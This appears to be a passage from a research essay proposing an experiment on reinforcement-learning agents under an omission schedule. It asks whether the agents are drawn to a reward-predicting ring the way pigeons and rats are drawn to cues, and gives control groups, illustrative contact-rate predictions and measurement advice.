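The first phase lasts 20,000 trials on a white floor. On some trials a blue ring appears at a random spot, and a reward of 1 follows 20 steps later. On others a green ring predicts reward equally well. No reward comes without a ring. A grey square appears just as often but is unrelated to reward. Half of the agents get the reward wherever they are and whatever they do. The other half have to touch the ring to earn it, so their history is like that of the CoinRun agent or the mice at the lever.

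In the second phase the floor turns black, and touching the blue ring cancels the reward for that trial. The agents learn for another 20,000 trials. An agent that avoids the ring gets every reward.

The experiment needs several comparisons:

- *Matched reward*: each agent has a partner that receives reward on exactly the same trials, whether or not the partner touches the ring. The ring predicts reward equally well for both, so any difference in contact comes from the omission rule.
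- *Extinction*: another group sees the ring but gets no more reward.
- *A harmless cue*: on some trials the green ring appears beside the blue one, and touching it has no effect.
- *The old setting*: after the second phase, researchers freeze each agent and test it on the white floor, the black floor and a floor of a new colour.
- *A built-in bias*: one group has a fixed bonus for approaching whatever predicts reward. If the test finds nothing unusual in this group, it can't detect the effect.

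If agents touch the unrelated grey square by accident on 5% of trials, the main explanations would predict roughly these rates of contact with the blue ring. The last row uses the pigeon model with a Pavlovian weight of 0.8 and $\mu = 5$, and the other figures are invented.

| Explanation | After free reward, before omission | Late in omission, after contact had earned reward | Further evidence |
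|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning from reward | 5% | 1% | Contact falls soon after the rule changes |
| Habit from long practice | 5% | 1%, but reached more slowly | More first-phase training delays the fall |
| Too little experience of holding back | 5% | 95% | A period of more random movement ends it |
| Unlearned omission rule | 5% | 50% | Partners with matched reward touch the ring equally often |
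| Attraction to the cue | 98% | 62% | Partners with matched reward touch it on 82% of trials, and agents switch to the harmless ring |

The first column may be the most informative. Agents that get free reward gain nothing by touching the ring, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives them no reason to seek it out. If they touched the ring far more often than the grey square, its value would be attracting them even though touching it had never earned them reward. If only the agents that had earned reward by contact kept touching it, habit or lack of experience would be the better explanation.

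If the agent made contact with the ring again on the white floor, that would mean it had learned where to avoid the ring without losing its old response. Testing it on a floor of a new colour would show which of the two behaviours it had generalised. An agent that avoided the ring everywhere would be more like SpireZero than like a rat after extinction.

Researchers should measure approach as well as contact, since rats under omission often stop pressing the lever but stay beside it. They could compare how close each agent comes to the ring and to the grey square, and how long it stays near each. Waiting beside the ring loses no reward, so a third phase could cancel the reward whenever the agent came within two squares of it. An agent that moved back to three squares away would still be following the cue, but only one that kept coming within two squares would be losing reward by doing so.

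Recording the critic's estimates would also be useful, although the CoinRun agent's behaviour at the wall suggests that a high value for the ring is not enough to show attraction. If the critic assigned the ring a high value and the actor still avoided it, the agent would predict reward from the ring, as the pigeon does from its cue, but would not be drawn to it.

Each group should contain about 100 training seeds, enough to make rare outcomes likely to appear. Each agent's contact rate matters as well as the group average. An average of 50% could come from 100 agents that each touch the ring on half their trials, or from 50 that always touch it and 50 that never do. The pigeon's feedback loop produces the first pattern, while the second would suggest that half the agents had never discovered the benefit of holding back.
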